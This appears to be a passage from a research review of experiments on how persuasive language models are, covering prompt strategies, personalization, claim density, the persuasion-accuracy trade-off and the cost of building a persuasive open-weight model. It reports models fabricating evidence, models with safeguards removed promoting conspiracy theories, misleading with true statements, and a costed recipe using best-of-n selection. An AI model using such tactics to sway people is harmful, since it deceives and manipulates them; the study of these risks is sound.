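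Being heard by a stranger who has come to your door may matter in a way that being heard by a program doesn't. The consent form had told participants that they might be talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic. The storytelling prompt had a similar problem. It called for authentic personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, so it told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, and the model had to make that person up.

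The length of the conversation could matter too. Under the deep canvassing prompt, the model holds back evidence until it understands the listener's main view. Participants could leave after two turns, and conversations ended after ten at most, so some participants may have gotten many questions and very little argument. Under the information prompt, the model starts with its strongest evidence, so even participants who leave early see it.

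Canvassers have also used the method mainly on attitudes towards groups of people, where a listener may have feelings to work through. The Science study covered hundreds of policies, and someone asked about high-speed rail may just want to know what it costs. Finally, the ranking is based on attitudes measured straight after the conversation, so a strategy with a smaller initial effect that lasts longer would rank poorly.

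We can conclude only that these models, following these prompts, did worse at deep canvassing and moral reframing in a short text chat than they did with the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their psychological strategies in general. This conclusion is useful for choosing a chatbot prompt but has little relevance to training human canvassers.

### Other experiments on people

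In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared four prompts by having models write single arguments of about 250 words. They asked for a compelling case in one prompt, an expert's mix of rhetorical appeals in another and logical reasoning in a third. The fourth, deceptive prompt let the models invent facts and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

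In the Science study, by contrast, telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive than the information prompt did. Both findings can be right. Anthropic's deceptive prompt invited the model to supply statistics and sources, much as the information prompt does, so part of its advantage may have come from the evidence-heavy style rather than the lying. Anthropic's readers also saw a single text they couldn't question, while participants in the Science study could ask the model where a number came from.

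In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini combine invented statistics with personal information about the listener. With this mixed strategy, the model had a 51% chance of shifting people's positions in a live debate, compared with 32% for written arguments by humans. But the two conditions differed in author, format and instructions, and only 33 people took part, so the comparison can't show that either the personal information or the invented statistics helped.

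In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) examined two explanations of why people change their minds. One is that a message persuades better when it fits the recipient's traits and beliefs. The other is that people are more easily persuaded when they engage actively with an argument, as in a conversation. All the AI treatments shifted attitudes compared with the control group, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than a single generic message.

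The result on tailoring is consistent with the Science study, which found a small benefit, but the result on conversation is not. In the Science study, conversation was more persuasive than a written message, at least at first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their sample was much larger, which makes it plausible that the smaller study missed an effect. The two teams also used different models, topics and styles of conversation, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement.

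Some evidence favours telling stories. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* rated the model's personal stories as persuasive more often than its logical appeals (50% against 34%). But they changed their stances most often after the model appealed to real sources, which is the tactic closest to the information prompt.

Such disagreements are hard to settle by pooling studies because there are few to pool. Only seven passed the screening for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, and its coding scheme had to allow for differences in model, topic, length, personalization and whether people could reply. Even within a single experiment, comparing conversations that happened to use different tactics doesn't settle much. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* relates each tactic to attitude change in this way, but warns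 against reading the results as causal because a model may switch tactics in response to a receptive listener.

The best instruction may also depend on whether the persuader wants to change attitudes or behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the information strategy in three of its four studies because of the earlier results on attitudes. The fourth study gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that stressed the tangible results of an individual's donation, because an earlier study had found this effective for changing behaviour. More facts about the problem may not help when someone already believes that a charity does good work but still doesn't give.

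### What personal information adds

A prompt can also include information about the person the model is talking to. In experiment 1, Hackenburg and colleagues added the participant's initial attitude and written reasons to the prompt. In the later experiments, they also included age, gender, education, party, ideology and several other details, and they used the information in fine-tuning and in the reward model that selects replies. Each time, they compared personalized conversations with otherwise similar ones in which the model or the reward model lacked the information.

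Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), which is about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it. The table shows the results by experiment and method.

| Experiment | Who did the general post-training | Persuasion method | Gain from personalization (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first chat | Researchers | Prompt only | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
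| 1, first chat | Developers | Prompt only | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second chat | Developer (GPT-4o) | Prompt only | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Researchers | Prompt only | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Researchers | SFT | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Researchers | Best-of-*n* | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Researchers | SFT and best-of-*n* | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developers | Prompt only | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
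| 2 | Developers | Best-of-*n* | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developers | Prompt only | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developers | Best-of-*n* | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

None of the estimates exceeds 1 percentage point, although several of the intervals extend above that. In experiment 2, personalization appeared to help most when a reward model could use the information to choose replies, but in experiment 3 the gain was larger from the prompt alone. The data therefore give no good reason to prefer one method of personalizing over another.

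Personal information makes a model more persuasive only if people respond differently to the same arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that these differences are small. Suppose an argument about jobs moves every listener by 9 points and an argument about carbon emissions moves every listener by 7. A model that knows nothing about its listeners can use the jobs argument every time and do as well as one that knows them. Now suppose half the listeners move 12 points on jobs and 4 on emissions, while the other half do the reverse. Using the same argument every time moves listeners by 8 points on average, while matching the argument to the listener moves them by 12.

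There are two other possible explanations. Participants replied for seven turns on average, so even a model given no background information could learn their concerns and respond to them. The 0.43pp would then measure the value of knowing those concerns in advance, not the value of tailoring itself. The estimate excludes the static messages, where the model couldn't learn from replies. Alternatively, the models may have used the background information badly. In Han and colleagues' simulations, the persuader benefited from a list of the listener's likely objections only after reinforcement learning.

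### Why Salvi and colleagues found a bigger effect

The 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best-known evidence that personalization is powerful. Dalmiere and colleagues cite it when they call personalization a decisive factor. They also report a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 with personal information, but that figure is the experiment's 81.2% increase in odds converted to a probability, not the share of opponents GPT-4 persuaded.

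That increase is measured against human debaters who didn't have the information, so it reflects both the change of debater and the effect of personalization. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalization. Even without the information, GPT-4 did somewhat better than the human debaters, though not significantly, which suggests that some of the increase comes from GPT-4 itself.

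The settings also differed. Salvi and colleagues assigned people a side and had them debate in fixed stages, which may give a debater less chance to learn what the opponent really thinks. Personalization supplies some of that information beforehand, so it may well help more in a structured debate than in an open conversation. But we can't tell how much more from the 81.2% estimate, which is much less precise than the Science study's because the 900 participants were spread over several conditions.

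Neither experiment tested the most ambitious kind of personalization, choosing a strategy to suit each listener, such as statistics for one person and a story for another. The reward model in the Science study compared only replies written under the same strategy prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that letting it choose among replies from different prompts would make the language model more persuasive. If listeners differ in which strategies persuade them, personal information would help the reward model choose.

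## Do these methods work by packing in more information?

Prompts and models that persuade people more also tend to produce more factual claims, and this probably explains much of their advantage. It explains less of the gain from best-of-*n* selection, which increases persuasion more than the few claims it adds would predict. Experiments that restrict what a model can write also suggest that information matters, but the restrictions change other things about the conversation too.

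Hackenburg and colleagues propose that training and prompting make models more persuasive largely by getting them to use more facts and evidence. To test this, they had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from 668,823 messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

### What one more claim is worth

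Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims per conversation under each of the eight prompts with participants' average attitude afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30pp increase in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Comparing individual conversations can mislead, because someone interested in high-speed rail may keep talking for ten turns, hear more claims and also be easier to persuade. Comparing prompts avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random, so such people should be spread evenly across the prompts.

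The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Here that share is 59% at the best estimate, but it ranges from under 1% to 98% across the interval. So the data show that persuasion rises with the number of claims, but not how much of the difference between prompts the claims account for.

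A second analysis covered every randomized combination of model, training method, prompt and personalization. The researchers used a statistical model to predict how many claims each combination would produce, then used those predictions to predict attitudes. They compared the result with the best prediction they could make directly from the combinations. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and 75% among models with developer post-training. These percentages describe differences between experimental conditions, not between individual people.

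The slope of 0.30pp also gives a rough check on individual methods. The next table multiplies each method's number of extra claims by 0.30pp and compares the result with the observed gain in persuasion.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain (pp) | Observed gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive combinations against the average conversation | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Best-of-*n* against no selection, open-weight Llama models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
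| Best-of-*n* against no selection, commercial models in experiment 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The prediction is fairly close for the most persuasive combinations, but it accounts for only about a seventh of the gain from best-of-*n* selection. The reward model must have chosen replies that were better in some other way, unless an extra claim adds far more persuasion when a model makes few claims.

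### Other explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. To conclude that the claims caused the extra persuasion, we would have to assume that the prompts affected attitudes only by changing the number of claims. But a model arguing for rail that adds figures on journey times, jobs and construction costs also writes longer messages. It may sound more confident and expert, and it is more likely to mention something the listener cares about.

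The best evidence on length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared models with several groups of human persuaders. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This makes length alone a less likely explanation, though the result is correlational.

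The same researchers measured confidence by counting maximizers (words such as "completely"), boosters and hedges. An earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues had linked a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders to its heavier use of maximizers. This time, the models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage.

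Several experiments have tested whether the apparent source of an argument matters. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked with a model that used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held. The researchers presented the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and detected no difference in its effectiveness. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for written policy messages. Messages labelled as AI-written moved readers 1.04 points less than those labelled as human-written, but the 95% interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more.

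The source can still matter in other ways. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT talked with people who held economic misconceptions and argued for economists' consensus view. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Experiments with labels also don't rule out that statistics themselves make a speaker seem expert. A listener might trust the rail advocate because it quotes many figures, even if no particular figure persuades them.

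Relevance is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tailoring messages to a person's background added little in the Science study and had no clear benefit in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. But an argument can also be relevant because it answers what the listener has just said, whatever their age or party. The reward model scores each candidate reply in light of the conversation so far, so it could favour the one that best answers the listener's last objection. This would make the language model more persuasive without adding many claims, which is the pattern in the table.

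Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated their analysis using participants' own ratings of how informative the conversation was, and again found that more informative conversations were more persuasive, so the result doesn't depend on how GPT-4o counts claims. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their new attitudes, and people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something. We therefore can't tell from these ratings whether information caused the change.

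### Chatbots told not to use facts

A more direct test is to tell a chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this with some of the chatbots in their experiments before the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates.

AFP reported, in an article carried by Vanguard, that chatbots without facts were "far less persuasive", but it gave no figure. The figures for voting intention in the paper's supplement are mixed. The share of participants who intended to vote for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative candidate in Canada, rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked with the ordinary chatbot supporting him and by 2.5 points after they talked with the version that avoided facts. The difference was statistically significant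 (*p* = .001).

The supplement reports no significant difference between the two versions for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. The facts may have mattered less in those conversations, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a difference in vote choice. Vote choice doesn't capture the change when someone warms to a candidate without switching to him.

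Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. Among supporters of the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski, his ordinary chatbot raised this likelihood by 4.4 points compared with his opponent's chatbot. The effect was 5.2 points smaller when the chatbot didn't personalize its messages, a significant difference, and 3.6 points smaller when it avoided facts, which was not quite significant. This is weak evidence that personalization can matter as much as facts for getting supporters to vote, because it comes from one subgroup and the other Polish candidate's ordinary chatbot did not significantly change his supporters' likelihood of voting.

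Because Lin and colleagues assigned the instruction at random, the drop in support for Poilievre is good evidence that telling that chatbot to avoid facts made it less persuasive. It doesn't show that the missing facts were the only reason. A model that can't cite evidence has to fill its messages with something else, and it may seem evasive when a voter asks for a source. Participants had reason to ask, since they knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes in a press summary. The test also compares using facts with avoiding them, so it doesn't show whether a model that already makes ten claims would be more persuasive if it made twenty.

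### Models held to human speed and length

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested the amount of information more directly by limiting how much a model could write. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, and in the three on political attitudes, every model used the information prompt. The models moved listeners by about 13pp compared with a control group, more than any group of people they faced. Ordinary online workers moved listeners by 4.7pp, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2pp, professional canvassers by 6.9pp and elite debaters by 8.3pp.

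The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

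The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Claims per conversation | Gap to unconstrained AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 4.2 |
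| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts are worked out from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of about 1.6 claims or 54%.)

The estimated difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0pp, with a 95% interval of about 1.7pp either way. The constraint therefore removed the AI's entire advantage over the best human group. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the constraint and 6.5 without it, so shorter conversations don't explain the loss.

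Listeners' ratings fit the idea that these methods work by packing in more information. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed themselves fell by slightly more than half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion.

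However, the constraint reduced the number of words as well as the number of claims, and it made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. A rough calculation from the averages also suggests that the constrained AI made more claims per 100 words (about 3.4, compared with 1.9 without the constraint), but this didn't make up for writing less. If information explains the result, then persuasion depends on the total amount the listener receives.

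The tie is evidence against the idea that only the number of claims matters, because the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference in another way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or responding more closely to what people said. The researchers' own model points weakly in the same direction. With the constrained AI included, human persuaders did 1.4pp better than AI with the same number of claims, although the 95% interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

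These results also allow a second attempt at explaining best-of-*n* selection. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40, so an extra claim adds more when a model makes few. Suppose the constraint's whole effect of 4.2pp came from cutting claims from 37 to 12. Each doubling would then add about 2.6pp. If the Llama models started from the Science study's overall average of 5.6 claims per conversation, the 1.15 claims that selection added would account for about 0.7pp. If they started from two claims, the figure would be about 1.7pp. Both are below the 2.32pp that selection actually added, but the lower starting point leaves a much smaller gap.

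The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may raise the chance of including one that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The second reason would also explain how selection could work without adding many claims. If a reward model can identify the argument that suits the listener, the reply doesn't need to include all the others.

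Another possibility is that long, rapid messages leave people too little time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because attitudes adopted without much thought tend to fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3pp to 0.4pp. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because so little of either effect remained.

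Researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of length by randomly varying how many factual claims a message contains while keeping word count and reply time the same. They could also test selection by having the reward model choose among replies with equal numbers of claims. Any remaining gain would have to come from which claims the model made or how it presented them.

### Persuading people to give money

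The fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, or had an unrelated conversation. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI increased the share of people who gave by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

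Claude's prompt told it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, so Claude was also using information to persuade. But the experiment didn't test Claude without those facts or limit it to human writing speed, so it can't show that information caused the extra donations. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven of the persuasion tactics the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for helping participants plan how they would act, and third largest for giving facts about the donation's impact. Someone who has just decided to give may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so we can't tell from these ratings which tactic worked.

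An earlier study by some of the same team found that information-dense conversations, which work well for changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action. The link between more claims and more persuasion may therefore not extend to behaviour.

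## Does a more persuasive model become less accurate?

In the Science study, more persuasive models were usually less accurate. The information prompt, best-of-*n* selection and OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o all increased persuasion and lowered the share of claims that were accurate. But on questions of policy, false claims don't seem to have persuaded people any better than true ones. Experiments on conspiracy theories have found that sticking to accurate claims reduces persuasion much more when the position itself is false.

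### Checking 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues had far too many claims to check by hand, so they used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), briefly justified the score and linked to its sources. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

To test this procedure, the two professionals who had counted claims in 198 messages also rated how accurate those claims were. Their ratings correlated with the search model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88), so the search model ranked claims much as the professionals did. The correlation would be just as high if the search model rated every claim ten points too low, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the overall figure of 81%. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version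 of GPT-4o, so the professionals didn't test how well the procedure works on GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o, which had the biggest drops in accuracy.

The information prompt also makes accuracy harder to measure, because it asks for facts that the listener is unlikely to know, and obscure facts are harder to confirm online. If the search model gave low scores to claims it couldn't confirm, some of the measured drop in accuracy would come from claims being more obscure rather than less accurate.

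### Accuracy by method

The table sets each method's effect on persuasion beside its effect on the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

| Comparison | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt against other prompts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.53 | −16 |
| Information prompt against other prompts, GPT-4.5 in experiment 3 | +5.02 | −10 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
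| Best-of-*n* against no selection, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| SFT against no SFT, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. By a rough calculation from these figures, it made at least twice as many accurate claims per conversation and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

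GPT-4.5's results are harder to interpret because its accuracy differed between experiments. In experiment 2, the information prompt lowered its accuracy from 70% to 56%. More than 30% of its claims in that experiment were inaccurate, a similar share to the tiny Llama-3.1-8B and about 13 points more than GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. But in experiment 3, GPT-4.5 was 72% accurate under the information prompt and 82% under the others, close to the study's average. The 16-point difference between the two experiments under the information prompt is as large as any effect in the table. This is a reason not to conclude from experiment 2 alone that newer models are becoming less truthful.

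The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, because both were tested in the same experiment. However, OpenAI's undisclosed post-training may have included one change that increased persuasion and an unrelated one that reduced accuracy.

Best-of-*n* selection reduced accuracy much less. Since the reward model did not score accuracy, a false claim counted against a reply only if it made the reply less convincing. El and Zou's simulated customers and voters gave models a similar incentive, and false claims usually became more common in those simulations too.

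Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate but not significantly more persuasive, so such training doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. This is consistent with the general pattern, which concerns methods that do increase persuasion.

Accuracy fell further with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training. Their conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average conversation. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

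### Do false claims persuade better?

False claims might be the reason a model persuades, because a model that invents evidence can choose whatever statistic best suits its case. Alternatively, a model told to supply more evidence may run short of facts it knows well and start adding doubtful claims, in which case inaccuracy would be a by-product of making more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (*p* = .006). Persuasion was 0.73 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .157).

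The result fits the by-product explanation, but the test is weak because the prompt barely changed what the model wrote. With an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 2.51 percentage points means about one extra false claim every seven conversations. Even if a false claim moved people one percentage point more than a true one, the average effect would rise by only 0.14pp, far too little for the experiment to detect. A fair test would need a model that made many more false claims under one prompt than under the other, while making the same number of claims overall.

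The researchers also used all their randomized conditions to predict attitude change from the total number of claims a model made and the number that were inaccurate. With the total held fixed, each extra inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so a larger effect would suggest that inaccurate claims are more persuasive. None of the three experiments showed a significant increase. This analysis covers many more models and prompts than the fabrication test, but conditions with more claims also tended to have more inaccurate ones, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

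*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* helps explain the pattern. Across its groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. If listeners had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total. Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up", and inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

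The term "by-product" is therefore slightly misleading. False claims seem to be no more persuasive than true ones, but they may be about as persuasive. A developer would probably lose little of the persuasive effect by replacing every false claim with a true one, but would lose some by only deleting the false claims. Replacing them is feasible for high-speed rail, since both sides of that debate have plenty of true facts to use. It is much harder when nearly all the facts support the other side.

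### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied this harder case. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then talked with a model that argued either for or against the theory. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. The figures below are therefore changes in belief and aren't directly comparable with the effects in the Science study.

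Two of the four experiments used GPT-4o and allowed it to lie. In one, the researchers had removed the model's safeguards, and it raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary version was about as persuasive, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it had been told to. On average, arguing for the truth gave the model no detectable advantage, but it may have made large changes of mind more likely. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

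In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false (scoring below 40 out of 100) fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a theory, its effect was 11.0 points, not significantly different from before.

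The model made about as many relevant claims with this instruction as without it (12.0 per conversation against 12.6, averaged over both sides of the argument), so fewer claims are unlikely to explain such a large drop. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory at all. Often it began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations where the model didn't comply, but by a rough calculation from their figures, those conversations account for about half of it and weaker persuasion in the others accounts for the rest.

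A model can also mislead people with true statements, a practice called paltering. It can stress suggestive facts, leave out context or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. In the experiment that allowed ordinary GPT-4o to lie, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. The experiment didn't randomize accuracy, so those conversations may have involved more plausible theories. Fact-checking each claim separately, as the Science study did, can't detect paltering. For example, a rail advocate who described only the projects that finished on budget could score 100% for accuracy while misleading the listener about how often rail projects go over budget.

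After hearing the case for a theory, participants talked with a model that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in the experiment without safeguards and to 3.2 points below it in the one with ordinary GPT-4o. However, the same researchers provided the correction immediately, and the audience of a real influence campaign would get less help than that.

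### Is the trade-off inevitable?

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards in place. In the prompt, they explicitly allowed each model to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
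|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. A higher rate of false claims evidently doesn't guarantee more persuasion, although the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, despite its instructions. Since the prompt invited fabrication, the table doesn't show how often these models make false claims when only asked to be persuasive.

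The same participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. The share who would post a message supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it. The largest increase after a model argued for it was 8.8 points, with Claude, and was not quite significant (*p* = .057). The posts were mock-ups that nobody published, but the gap suggests that people want more certainty before repeating a conspiracy theory than before privately giving it some credence.

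The best recent evidence on ordinary political issues comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Some models were far less accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were more accurate, so a model can be both more persuasive and more accurate than the people it is compared with. However, all the models used the information prompt, which may still have reduced each model's accuracy.

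The Science study also found that, among open-weight models that received identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off Hackenburg and colleagues describe between persuasion and accuracy applies to particular prompts and training methods. A model with more factual knowledge can supply extra claims without making as many of them up.

A developer could try to avoid the trade-off by having the reward model score truth as well as persuasion. In best-of-*n* selection, for example, a fact-checking model could mark down candidates with false claims. If true and false claims are about equally persuasive, this should reduce persuasion only slightly on most policy questions. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who told GPT-4o to optimise for both accuracy and persuasion and found its arguments against conspiracy theories about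 as effective as before. But they tested an instruction, not a trained reward, and a reward for accurate claims could teach a model with a weak case to mislead people with true statements instead.

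## What would it cost to build a persuasive model from open weights?

Copying the method that made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o would cost around £130,000, nearly all of it to pay people to talk with a model. The computing needed to turn the raw 8-billion-parameter model into a conversational one would cost about £20. Better instructions cost nothing, and in the Science study they added almost as much persuasion as the training method did. These figures rest on assumed prices, but doubling or halving any of them would still leave human data far more expensive than computing.

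Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that "even actors with limited computational resources" could potentially train and deploy highly persuasive models. Their main evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a reward model selected its replies. But that reward model was not open, and GPT-4o was less persuasive than its reputation suggests.

### What the small model matched

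The table shows persuasive effects from two of the Science study's experiments. Each figure is an average across all eight prompts, including the ones that worked badly.

| Model | Experiment | Best-of-*n* selection | Effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | No | 5.93 | 5.08 to 6.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | Yes | 8.97 | 8.06 to 9.88 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2 | No | 7.64 | 6.93 to 8.35 |
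| GPT-3.5 | 2 | No | 8.38 | 7.16 to 9.60 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 | No | 8.55 | 7.30 to 9.79 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | No | 11.44 | 10.09 to 12.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3 | No | 11.76 | 10.92 to 12.61 |

Selection can evidently make up for a large difference in scale. With selection, the small Llama beat Llama-3.1-405B used without selection by 1.3pp, although the larger model took about fifty times as much computing to pre-train. The small Llama also did slightly better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

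However, the August 2024 GPT-4o was barely more persuasive than the much older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 was about 2.5pp ahead of the small Llama in the same experiment. The March 2025 GPT-4o was about 2.8pp ahead of the small Llama, though that figure compares results from two experiments. Such comparisons are usually risky, but the August 2024 GPT-4o scored 8.55pp in one experiment and 8.62pp in the other, so conditions were probably similar. The small model had therefore caught up with one commercial model, but OpenAI's newer models, which are now old themselves, were already well ahead of it.

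### The part that wasn't open

Hackenburg and colleagues made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. The experiment therefore compared GPT-4o alone with a small model that used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to help choose every reply.

Downloading Llama would not let someone using this method avoid a company's control, because OpenAI kept the reward model on its own servers. OpenAI could have suspended the account at any time, and the persuader's effect would then have fallen back to 5.93pp. The training conversations and every candidate reply also had to pass through OpenAI's systems, where the company could in principle have noticed what its customer was doing.

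An open-weight reward model could replace GPT-4o if it predicted persuasion as well. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reward model in all their selection experiments, so their results don't show whether one would. Llama-3.1-405B is a plausible substitute because it was nearly as persuasive as GPT-4o without any help, but a model that writes persuasive replies may not be as good at recognising them.

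The training data would be harder to replace. Hackenburg and colleagues have not made the 56,283 conversations from experiment 1 public, to protect participants' privacy, so a newcomer would have to collect new ones. (Experiment 1 included only about 47,800 persuasive conversations with complete results, so the training set probably contained some of the control group's chats about dogs and phones too.)

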